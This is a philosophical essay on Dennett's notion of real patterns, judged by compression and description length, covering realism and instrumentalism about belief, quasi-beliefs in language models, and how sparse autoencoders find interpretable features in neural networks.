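In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) holds that large-scale objects are patterns, and that whether such a pattern is real depends on the usefulness of the theories that include it, especially their "explanatory power and predictive reliability". He introduced this principle, which he named Dennett's Criterion, in *Everett and Structure*.

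His example is a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. It contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and each one's position and velocity take six numbers to specify. Fluid dynamics instead describes how density, pressure and temperature vary across the box, and it predicts the fluid's large-scale behaviour very well. In practice nobody could calculate that behaviour from the atoms. So the fluid is real, even though a complete list of the atoms doesn't include it. The criterion excludes patterns like the coin tosses, since no useful theory refers to them.

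*The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) raises an objection with a noisy checkerboard much like Dennett's frames. A theory of where the small squares fall would sensibly start with the large checkerboard. But whether the theory should include the checkerboard depends on how much error we will accept, and a fundamental theory that allows no error must leave it out. Wallace can agree about the fundamental theory, since his criterion is meant for large-scale objects. He would find it harder to avoid the conclusion that usefulness depends on what we want from a theory.

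Wallace also has doubts about the word "real". If we sort patterns into real ones and mere ones, we have already granted that the mere ones exist. And a physicist who uses fluid dynamics will do the same work whether or not they call fluids real.

Wallace's solution is to separate a mathematical fact from a choice of words. Under certain assumptions, physicists can derive the equations for fluids, approximately, from the equations for atoms. Whether this derivation works doesn't depend on our interests. We then choose to describe the result in ordinary language as a thing with properties, because that is helpful. This account is persuasive for fluids but less so for beliefs, since nobody has derived folk psychology from physics or neuroscience. Wallace says that only fragments of such a reduction exist, and he is very tentative about his conclusions outside physics.

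### Why a label isn't a small copy

Wallace's fluid also shows that a good high-level theory may leave out most of what the low-level one contains. Tyler Millhouse argued in two 2021 papers that this kind of gap is a problem for Dennett. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, and that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones. Dennett inferred that a high-level model compresses the system's detailed behaviour, and so must depend on patterns in it. Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this inference and undermines the usual case for real patterns.

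Photographs show why the inference is doubtful. A program that compresses a photograph keeps enough information to rebuild the picture, at least roughly. A program that detects cats outputs only "cat" or "no cat". That is at most one bit of information about a file that may contain millions, and nobody could rebuild the picture from it. The detector may be simple, accurate and very useful without compressing the photograph.

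Attributing a belief is more like detecting a cat, in that it discards detail. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, imagines sending a text message about what someone is doing. We could list the position and velocity of every particle in their body, or write that they are sitting in a certain room. The short message is much cheaper to send, but the recipient can't work out from it where the particles are.

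Dennett could answer that the data to compress are a person's actions, not her particles. Attributing beliefs and desires to her would shorten a list such as "ordered 500 shares, cancelled lunch, phoned her brother". But someone has to describe her movements as actions first, and much of the pattern may come from how they do that.

### How much work the translation does

Millhouse's other paper, *Really Real Patterns*, is about this step. The Santa Fe Institute, where he worked at the time, summarises his view as saying that the more complex the interpretation we need, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures an interpretation's complexity by the length of the program that would carry it out. If a pattern is really present in a physical system, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into the terms of the pattern.

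Suppose somebody claims that a brick wall is playing chess. They measure how the wall vibrates each second and write a table that pairs each measurement with a move from a famous game. The moves make sense. But if a player has about thirty legal moves at each turn, it takes about five bits to specify one, so the table needs about 400 bits for a game of eighty moves, as many as it would take to write out the game. The table also doesn't help predict the next vibration.

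Dennett imagined a chess-playing machine built in the Game of Life, whose moves we can read using a key that matches streams of gliders to chess moves. The key may be long and hard to work out, but it is the same for every game the machine plays. Because the key stays fixed, we are finding the chess in the machine rather than putting it there ourselves.

According to Geometry Matters, Millhouse thinks a translation tends to be simple if the physical states that stand for one thing resemble each other and differ from those that stand for something else. In an ordinary computer circuit, for example, low voltages stand for 0 and high voltages for 1, so the translation needs only a single cutoff voltage.

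The Santa Fe Institute's example of a bogus pattern comes from a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that seemed to show it taking other people's perspectives. This doesn't seem the best illustration of a long translation, because the main problem with the salmon's pattern is that it isn't projectible. A brain scan contains so many measurements that a few are likely to match almost anything by chance, and the match would probably have disappeared in a second scan.

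Millhouse's criterion is also stricter than it looks when we apply it to Dennett's own examples. The many movements that would have placed the order in Dennett's stockbroker example needn't resemble one another. Dennett used this against the Martians, but it also means that a program to translate movements into orders might have to be very long. The criterion would be easier to meet if each belief corresponded to a distinctive brain state, which is closer to Fodor's picture than to Dennett's.

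### The brain as a compressor

Gładziejewski sets aside the question of which patterns are best and asks how people come to see the ones they do. He begins with description length. With an ideal code, the length of a description is the negative logarithm of a probability, so that

L(M) + L(D|M) ≈ −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D|M)

where P(M) is the probability of a model before we see the data, and P(D|M) is the probability that the model gives to the data. By Bayes' rule, the model that makes this sum smallest is also the most probable one once we have seen the data. For our string of 32 digits, the description that uses 01 is a little under seven bits shorter than the one that uses 0111, and this corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1 in its favour.

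Predictive processing is a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and adjusts its model of the world to reduce the errors. Working out the exact probability of every model would be too difficult, so on this theory the brain settles for an approximation, Q(M), and makes the following quantity as small as it can:

Σ Q(M) log [Q(M) / P(M)] − Σ Q(M) log P(D|M)

The first sum measures how far the brain has moved from what it expected before the data arrived. The second, with its minus sign, measures how badly the models the brain now favours fit the data. The two correspond roughly to the number of bits needed to describe a pattern and the number needed to list its exceptions. If the theory is right, perception is a way of finding real patterns in sensory data.

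Gładziejewski uses this to explain why people see cats but not an object made up of a cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard. A cat's paws, body and tail move together, so treating them as one thing makes each easier to predict, whereas grouping the whiskers, crust and dust doesn't help predict any of them. McAllister needs some explanation of this difference, since he thinks every pattern we could pick out has a structure in the world behind it.

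But it doesn't answer McAllister's objection, for two reasons. First, McAllister ruled out any test that depends on what is useful to us. The odds depend on P(M), and Gładziejewski accepts that the practical needs of a brain's ancestors and owner shaped the kinds of model it can use. Second, McAllister was asking which patterns correspond to structures in the outside world, and Gładziejewski's patterns are in sensory data. He says a brain in a vat with the same sensory input as ours would find the same patterns, and that its doors would be as real as ours in this sense.

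It would be unfair to hold this against Gładziejewski, who didn't set out to answer the objection. McAllister's conditions may also be impossible to meet. Every test here depends on some choice of data, language or acceptable error, but once we have made those choices, we don't decide which patterns pass.

### Four tests

We can take four tests from these proposals, and apply them to beliefs or to anything else that somebody claims is a real pattern:

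- Compression: the pattern and its exceptions together take fewer bits to state than the bit map. The coin-toss pattern fails this test.
- Projectibility: the pattern predicts better than chance on data that nobody used to find it. The dead salmon's social skills would probably fail.
- Non-redundancy: no simpler pattern already provides all the information that this one gives about the data. The padded string fails.
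- Simplicity of the translation: a short program can turn the system's states into the terms of the pattern, and the same program works for new states. The wall that plays chess fails.

Everyday attributions of belief are clearly projectible, and they compress any record that already describes people's movements as orders, promises and purchases. It is much less clear that a short program could produce such a record from the movements alone. Churchland would expect belief to fail the non-redundancy test once neuroscience provides a better pattern. But that pattern would also have to be simpler than folk psychology under Suñé and Martínez's definition, and a theory of the brain may well not be simpler.

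## Is there a stable position between instrumentalism and realism?

Dennett and Davidson both looked for beliefs in the pattern of what people do, and both thought that more than one interpretation of a person could be correct. But Dennett allowed correct interpretations to diverge much further than Davidson did, which makes Dennett's mild realism harder to defend as realism.

Dennett traced the disagreement to W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation, a principle both men accepted. In 1960 Quine argued that two manuals for translating a language could fit everything its speakers say and do and still conflict, with no fact to determine which was right. He compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, whose twigs and branches differ inside.

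Beliefs raise the same problem, because we have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (Engel 1995) gives an example in which one interpreter says Raoul believes rutabagas are fruits, and another says he believes they are vegetables. If Raoul calls them fruits, the second interpreter can reply that he uses "fruit" for any plant that people eat. If both interpretations fit everything he says and does, Quine's principle implies that no fact decides between them.

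### Two scales or two thermometers?

Davidson thought this was harmless. The air can be at 0 °C and 32 °F without contradiction, because a formula converts any reading on one scale into a reading on the other:

F = 1.8C + 32

Davidson said the same about the numbers we might use to record how much someone values three options. If 1, 2 and 3 work, so do −17, −2 and 13, which we get by multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32. In both sets the middle option lies exactly halfway between the others, and the numbers record facts of that kind. He thought we measure other people's thoughts with our own sentences in much the same way. We can match sentences to thoughts in many ways, and whatever stays the same across all of them is the fact about what the person thinks.

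Dennett called the analogy flawed. In his own example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires, but they idealise her in slightly different ways and so sometimes make different predictions. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

Suppose they answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do. They agree and are right 870 times, agree and are wrong 70 times, and disagree about the other 60. One of them must be right whenever they disagree, so if they split these cases evenly, each scores 900 out of 1,000.

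Over the long run there may be no reason to prefer either theory, even though an observer who saw only one disagreement would think the winner's was better. This holds only if the wins follow no pattern. If Brown always won on questions about money and Jones always won on questions about her family, someone could follow each man on his best subject and score 930. Dennett's case requires that neither man can learn from the other's successes in this way.

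Both interpretations then describe real patterns by Dennett's criterion. Recording the 1,000 outcomes one by one takes 1,000 bits. Someone who already has one man's predictions needs only about 469 bits to correct them. Having both sets of predictions reduces this to about 419 bits, because the disagreements show where mistakes are most likely. So neither interpretation makes the other redundant, although a gambler with both who had to answer every question would still expect to get only 900 right.

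A realist will say that Brown and Jones are more like two poor thermometers than two temperature scales. If one thermometer showed that a pond would freeze overnight and another showed that it wouldn't, we would conclude that at least one was inaccurate. We can say this because different ways of measuring temperature converge as we improve them. Dennett accepted that one interpretation will often become better supported than its rival as evidence comes in, and denied only that this must always happen.

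He also made the possibility depend on Fodor being wrong about the brain, since inner sentences could settle what Ella intended, so the case isn't evidence against Fodor. Even without inner sentences, the tie may depend on what an interpreter is allowed to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while the philosopher David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about the person.

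### What if Ella does kill herself?

Dennett thought even this needn't show that Brown had the better interpretation. Jones can treat his mistake as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. In the last few seconds the evidence would favour Brown. But no one could have predicted those seconds much earlier without studying the details of her brain and body, which both men had agreed to ignore.

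Jones can't excuse every failure this way. Suppose he insisted that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't believe the gun was loaded, and then invented a fantasy to explain her mistake. Dennett took this kind of defence as a sign that an interpretation is simply wrong.

The comparison with steak and lobster seems too quick, though. A dinner order has few consequences, but if Ella had intended to die for weeks, that intention would probably have affected many other things she did. Brown should then have been right in more than half of the disagreements. If she decided suddenly, the score could have stayed tied, but then it is less clear that Brown had detected an intention rather than made a lucky guess. It is easier to imagine two interpretations staying tied for years if they differ over isolated acts than if they differ over something that shapes much of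 a person's life.

An earlier example of Dennett's avoids this difficulty. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but treat it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett said the question of which program it is really running has no answer. This example is closer to Quine's original idea, because no future behaviour could favour either side.

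### Sea charts and horoscopes

Rorty denied that any kind of realism could explain why folk psychology works. Dennett had some sympathy with this, because he had set aside questions about the ultimate status of beliefs and electrons alike. He borrowed this approach from the philosopher Arthur Fine, who called it the natural ontological attitude. But Dennett thought people who take this attitude still sometimes explain success by accuracy. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date sea chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are.

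People manage their relationships better with folk psychology than with astrology, and the difference needs explaining. Dennett imagined Rorty replying that the success of folk psychology is something its users agree to see. But astrologers also agree with one another and have an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett answered that people have got rich "only by selling the patterns to others", never by betting on them.

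This works only if someone can settle the bets without using folk psychology. To decide whether Ella changed her mind or kept her promise, we already have to interpret her. Two enthusiasts for folk psychology could credit each other with successes of this kind, just as two astrologers might. But if a lecturer says he will be at an airport on Thursday, a camera can show whether he arrives. We can check many predictions this way, which is enough to distinguish folk psychology from astrology. It doesn't show that every belief attribution is objective, because some may make no difference to anything a camera could record.

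### Churchland's bet

Churchland compared a spoken sentence to a "one-dimensional projection" of a four- or five-dimensional state of the speaker's brain. A cube's shadow is also a projection. It depends on the cube but leaves out a lot, and other solids could cast the same shadow. If sentences are related to brain states in this way, it makes sense to want a theory of the brain states themselves.

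Dennett agreed that neuroscientists could, in principle, predict some of what counts as noise in folk psychology. He objected that such predictions require far more calculation and are harder to carry over to new cases. He thought people would ignore a theory of the brain that was hardly shorter than a neuron-by-neuron bit map, just as they ignore philosophers who tell them to stop believing in tables. He thought a better general theory than folk psychology was possible, but he invited anyone who expected one to discuss the odds with him.

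Dennett called Churchland's expectation a hunch, which Champagne considers uncharitable. On Champagne's reading, Churchland bases his forecast on the principle that science should aim for a complete account. Belief talk can't meet this aim, because it discards physical detail. A materialist may also say that noise exists only in our descriptions, since matter itself is never vague or distorted. On that view, a theory that tolerates noise has lost touch with what is really there.

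Champagne nevertheless sides with Dennett, because no science meets this standard. Astronomers explain the planets' motions with Newton's laws rather than a list of every position each planet has occupied. The laws compress that list and leave out a great deal about the planets themselves. A standard that allowed no noise would rule out neuroscience as well as folk psychology.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to compression in general. But Churchland could accept it and still expect a compressed theory of the brain that doesn't mention beliefs. Dennett's argument about how much computation prediction takes makes such a theory less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows how simple the theory could be.

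### What connects the pattern to the brain?

Fodor complained that with instrumentalism "you get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain", and mild realism invites the same complaint. Dennett wrote that belief is perfectly objective, but that we can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy and confirm it only by that strategy's success. Engel asks how both can be true. Calling belief objective is realism, but tying its existence to how we check for it sounds like the view that there is nothing more to a fact than the evidence we could have for it.

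A pattern can be objective even if recognizing it requires a particular way of interpreting things. Nobody can see that a king is in checkmate without knowing the rules of chess, but it is in checkmate whether or not anyone notices. It is harder to say what is objective about a pattern when the pattern is a belief.

The philosopher John Haugeland pressed this question in his 1993 essay "Pattern and Being". According to Engel, Haugeland thought Dennett wavered about what it means to call a pattern real. It might mean only that the pattern's elements are real, such as the dots on a page or the birds in a flock, but nobody doubted that. If it means that the arrangement is real, its features might belong to the arrangement itself or to our way of recognising it, as when we see a flock of birds as a V or a cloud as a man's profile. If a pattern were real only because we see it that way, Dennett's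 view would be the same as Rorty's.

Engel doesn't think this objection succeeds as it stands. When Dennett called patterns recognisable, he meant that the data aren't mathematically random, not that any particular person would recognise the patterns. He treated the whole universe as a potential observer in a reply published in the same book as Haugeland's essay.

If the data aren't random, they contain some order, but it doesn't follow that a flock is correctly described as a V, or a person as a believer. Haugeland thought that whether we recognise something correctly must depend on the thing itself, judged by standards "induced from above", that is, from the level of the pattern. The rules of chess, for example, determine what counts as a rook, so a piece of wood is a rook in a game only if the players move it as the rules require. For beliefs, the standard would be rationality, so people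 would have beliefs only if what they think and do mostly makes sense. Dennett relied on this standard whenever he took the intentional stance, but his definition of a real pattern doesn't mention it.

Engel's own objection is about how beliefs connect to the brain. Dennett compared recognizing a pattern to transduction, as when a telephone turns an electric current into sound. A telephone works because a law relates the current to the sound. If similar laws relate brain states to beliefs, Engel argues, Dennett's position comes close to Fodor's or to Churchland's. If there are no such laws, the match between brain states and beliefs looks like a coincidence. Engel compares this with the theory of the seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who thought mind and body correspond only because God coordinates them.

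Davidson tried to explain how beliefs can be causes without strict laws. We can say that a car crashed because the road was slippery, although no exact law of physics includes slipperiness. Physicists can replace this rough explanation with a better one about the road surface. Davidson thought explanations by beliefs and desires were different, because we use them to see what made an action attractive to the person who did it. Engel objects that this still doesn't explain the match between mind and brain.

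The chess-playing machine in the Game of Life suggests an answer. Very different arrangements of cells could play the same game, so there needn't be a single law that relates cells to chess moves. But for each arrangement, the rule for the cells explains why the right moves appear, and this is no coincidence, because someone designed the arrangement to play chess. Evolution and learning might similarly explain why many different brains produce the same pattern of behaviour. This avoids Engel's dilemma in principle, but nobody has explained a person's beliefs in this way, so Dennett was assuming that such an explanation exists.

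Engel also raises a problem about causes, taken from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If events in a woman's brain are enough to make her board up her windows, her belief about the hurricane seems unnecessary as a cause. One possible reply is that the belief and the brain events aren't rival causes. When a glider hits another pattern and breaks it, we don't need to ask whether the glider or its cells did the damage, because the glider consists of those cells. The reply is less convincing for beliefs, because nobody can yet say which events in the brain a belief consists of.

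### True on every good interpretation

Engel thinks Dennett must avoid the view that a claim about what someone believes is true if and only if an interpreter taking the intentional stance could attribute that belief to them in a way that predicts their behaviour. Dennett wanted to say that there is also a real order in the person's behaviour.

The Ella case shows another reason the condition fails. If we extend the condition to intentions, Brown can attribute to Ella an intention to kill herself, and Jones can attribute to her an intention to go on living. Both interpretations predict her behaviour well, so both attributions count as true under the condition. She might be torn between the two, but neither man says that she is.

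A stricter condition avoids the contradiction. An attribution is true if all the best interpretations include it, false if they all exclude it, and otherwise indeterminate. There is then a fact about Ella's mind wherever Brown and Jones agree, but not where they disagree. Similarly, geographers may disagree about exactly where a mountain ends, but nobody doubts that the summit is part of it.

On this version, mild realism is a stable position. It is realist about most of what we say about people, and it doesn't require a sentence in the head for each belief. But it needs a standard for which interpretations count as best. If we included interpretations that scored 85 per cent, more of them would conflict with each other, and fewer of Ella's beliefs would be determinate.

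Dennett's own wording suggests a less realist view. He said that Brown and Jones might describe two equally real patterns, and that the choice between them would be up to the observer, "a matter to be decided on idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds." If so, an attribution is true only relative to a chosen pattern, which is hard to distinguish from instrumentalism in the disputed cases. He could reasonably refuse to label his view as a whole, since it treats different attributions differently. But refusing leaves open which attributions are true without qualification, a question the stricter condition at least answers.

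### Other intermediate views

Other philosophers have tried to avoid both inner sentences and pure instrumentalism. The easiest way to compare their views is to ask what, on each view, would make it true that a woman expects a hurricane.

| View | What makes it true that she expects a hurricane |
|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | She tends to act, think and feel roughly as people do when they expect one |
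| Measurement view | She is in the state that the sentence "A hurricane is coming" picks out, as a number picks out a temperature |
| Mental fictionalism | Nothing makes it literally true, but it is correct within a useful fiction |
| Quasi-interpretivism | It doesn't say, but she has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret her behaviour in this way |

Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading defender of dispositionalism, argues that facts about belief depend on what people do and experience, and on what they would do and experience in other circumstances, not on the deep architecture of the mind. This allows for partial cases of belief. A man may sincerely say that flying is safe but grip the armrest throughout every flight. A dispositionalist can describe all of this and say that he partly believes flying is safe, without looking for a further fact about what he really thinks.

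On the dispositionalist view, there may have been a fact about what Ella would do in each situation, even if neither Brown nor Jones could have known it. Dispositionalism can therefore be more realist than Dennett about cases that no interpreter could settle in practice. But dispositionalists have to say which dispositions go with which belief, and this is hard because people who expect a hurricane do very different things, depending on what else they believe and want.

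Since dispositionalism doesn't require any particular inner structure, it could apply to machines, but its account of belief also involves conscious experience, which machines may lack. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model for assessing whether a system can be conscious. For current language models, the estimated probability ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They present these numbers to show how much the assumptions matter. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also defined a modified notion, "belief*", which sets aside the question of consciousness.

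The measurement view develops the analogy with temperature that Churchland, Davidson and Dennett all used. Robert Matthews defended the view at length in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). Just as a room at 20 °C doesn't contain the number 20, someone who believes a hurricane is coming needn't have a sentence about a hurricane in their brain. If the view is right, the fact that we report beliefs in sentences gives us no reason to expect sentences in the brain. But the view doesn't count against Fodor's other arguments for them, such as the one from systematicity.

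We know which features of temperature readings reflect the temperature itself and which depend on the scale. The gap between 10 °C and 20 °C is the same size as the gap between 20 °C and 30 °C, and the gaps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 is twice 10 while 68 is not twice 50, so the doubling depends on the scale. A complete measurement theory of belief would identify which features of our sentences are like the equal gaps and which are like the doubling. Without one, we can't tell whether Brown and Jones are using different scales or one of them has made a mistake.

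### Who is playing the part?

Mental fictionalism is the view that talking about minds as if they contained things like sentences and pictures is a useful pretence. Adam Toon defends a version of it in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) uses the idea of make-believe to explain our conversations with computer programs.

A fictionalist can use folk psychology without believing in inner sentences, just as readers can follow a novel without thinking that its characters have minds. But the fictionalist still has to explain why the fiction succeeds. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) raises this problem for people who regard a language model's apparent beliefs as mere role-play. We can predict what an angry character will do on stage because an actor with real intentions is portraying the anger. If the model has no mental states, it is unclear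 who or what is playing the part.

One answer is that the model assembles its lines from patterns in human writing. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. He thinks the comparison fits early language models, which drifted between voices and personalities, better than current assistants. Further training has given current assistants fairly stable characters, and they now search the web and use other software. He proposes that we could instead attribute beliefs to them in a limited way and by degrees.

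The problem is worse for fictionalism about people, since people have no author or actor behind them. A fictionalist could reasonably reply that the patterns in people's behaviour are real and only the picture of inner sentences is made up. But that makes the view very close to Dennett's, differing mainly over whether to call the attributions true.

### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as showing that it believes this. Interpretivists offer the same condition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are ever beliefs.

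The word "quasi-believes" is useful in practice. A programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and so predict which commands it will use, without first settling whether the model has a mind. The idea also resembles Dennett's 1971 position as Stich (2011) describes it in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*.

Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that a flat has a certain layout. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as wanting to know more about its user. He thinks that ELIZA and modern language models differ in kind, and that the new term hides this difference.

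*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to tell such cases apart. It argues that we are justified in explaining an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks, even when a chemical explanation is also possible, because the animal seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat would presumably fail this test, because one mechanism explains everything it does. ELIZA would probably fail too, since a short list of rules for rearranging the user's sentences explains its replies.

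Congdon also objects that a language model's quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be of much use, because someone can reverse them by telling the model to play a villain. Chalmers thinks current models behave consistently enough for interpretation to work, even though it fails in some areas. The villain case may not be a good counterexample. A model that plays a liar convincingly has to avoid the true answer, so its replies may still depend on information about the true answer. We might predict both its lies and its honest replies better by attributing to it one stable set of quasi-beliefs and a change in quasi-desires.

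Even a stable quasi-belief might not be a belief. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) responds to the objection that treating AI systems as agents is only a useful heuristic. It argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the heuristic's usefulness is at least good evidence that they really are agents. But Dennett made a stronger claim in 1981, that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable when treated as an agent. If usefulness is only evidence of belief, then belief consists in something else, and a mild realist has to say what that is or deny that anything more is needed. Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief avoids this choice only because it isn't a theory of belief.

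## Are the features found inside neural networks compressed descriptions?

So far, the data to compress have been dots on a page or the behavior of people and machines. Interpretability researchers describe a neural network's internal activations in terms of features. If this description takes fewer bits than the bit map of the activations, the features are real patterns by Dennett's criterion, whether or not the network believes anything.

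An activation in a medium-sized language model is a list of about 4,096 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is usually a direction in this space that seems to stand for something, such as a place, a language or a style of writing. Researchers hope to describe each activation as a sum of a few features, for example a lot of "bridge", some "San Francisco" and a little "question".

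The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers tested it. The feature was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that referred to it, in several languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks. The researchers then steered the model, which means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

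Developers now use steering to correct faults. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering a question in English. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and when they suppressed it, the model answered in English throughout.

### More features than dimensions

Some neurons, the individual computing units in a network, come close to standing for one concept, but most respond to several unrelated things. One reason is that a network can use more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

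*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny network that has to pass five features through a layer of only two numbers. After training, the directions that represent the features often point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose each direction is a vector of length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Measuring the activation along each direction then gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network can subtract 0.31 from each reading and replace anything negative with zero, so that only the first feature's reading is above zero.

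This fails if two features that aren't neighbours are active together. Each then reads 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so only the inactive feature is left after the subtraction. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Larger spaces can fit many more directions with little overlap. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. Networks can also use the same neurons for different computations. Braun and his co-authors trained one to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

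*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats superposition as the network's own compression of information, which saves space but introduces some errors. To find the features, researchers have to undo this compression.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few features. The one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) handles activations of 768 numbers from a vision model, and has three steps:

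1. An encoder uses the activation to calculate a score for each of 8,192 features.
2. Negative scores become zero. The scores that remain are the strengths of the active features.
3. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original activation.

If x is the activation, z the list of strengths and x̂ the reconstruction, we can write this as

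z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The Ws and bs are numbers that training adjusts, and W_dec is the dictionary, with one direction for each feature. Apart from details of averaging, training tries to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every activation, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to mean anything. If λ is too large, the autoencoder uses very few features and misses most of the activation. Some autoencoders have a fixed limit on the number of features instead of a penalty. Those in *Qwen-Scope* keep only the 50 or 100 strongest.

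This objective includes no terms for bridges or languages. Researchers find out afterwards what a feature seems to stand for, for example by comparing its average strength on Chinese and English texts.

*Position* (2025) points out that ordinary autoencoders compress data into fewer numbers, while a sparse autoencoder can produce more numbers than it receives. Its output can still be a shorter description because nearly all of those numbers are zero. A sender can list only the few active features, just as one can describe a nearly perfect frame by listing only the wrong dots.

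### A search for short descriptions

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes this comparison with sending a message explicit. The sender transmits the active features, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. The number of active features measures the length of the message, and the squared error measures its inaccuracy. The dictionary doesn't count toward the length because both sides already have it. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) studies a similar method that adds a penalty for each dictionary item used at all. Its objective therefore penalizes the errors, the strengths and the number of dictionary items used.

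We can also derive the autoencoder's objective from the rule that an ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for something with probability P. If the errors are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve, the number of bits needed to code an error grows with its square. If strengths follow an exponential distribution, so that large ones are much rarer than small ones, the number of bits needed to code a strength grows in proportion to it. Adding these bit counts gives the two terms of the objective, apart from constants. Training a sparse autoencoder is therefore a search for a short two-part description, though only among descriptions that add up directions.

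A larger dictionary needs longer names for its items, but the objective's sparsity penalty doesn't count their length. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have a separate item for every activation, so that only one feature would be active at a time. This is the same trick as sending frame F by sending the letter "F".

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. If L₀ features are active, the dictionary has D items and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

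L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

They applied this to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using an autoencoder with 25,000 features, of which about 65 were active for each token. At 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the message takes 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

For the extreme case, they imagined a dictionary with an item for every possible text of 128 tokens and gave a description length of 13,993 bits. This seems to be a mistake, because they multiplied the 7 bits by the length of the item's name, when the formula adds them. The corrected figure is about 2,006 bits, still more than 1,405.

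They also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. In the autoencoder with the shortest descriptions, the features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. When fewer features were active at once, they looked more like whole digits, and when more were active, they looked like small fragments. This result is encouraging because the shortest description used the parts a person might choose, but handwriting is a favourable case because people write digits in strokes.

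Description length can also be used to decide whether a combination of features should have its own feature. If A and B each occur 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, an autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer features active on average (here 0.19 instead of 0.20), so the sparsity penalty favours it. But it takes 0.95 bits per activation to specify which features are present, compared with 0.94 for the two-feature version. If A and B occurred together 8 per cent of the time, the three-feature version would take only 0.69 bits, and a separate feature for "both" would be worth having.

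Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used description length to question whether a feature should be a single direction. They grouped directions into blocks that switch on together and counted the bits needed to describe activations in DINOv3, a vision model. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

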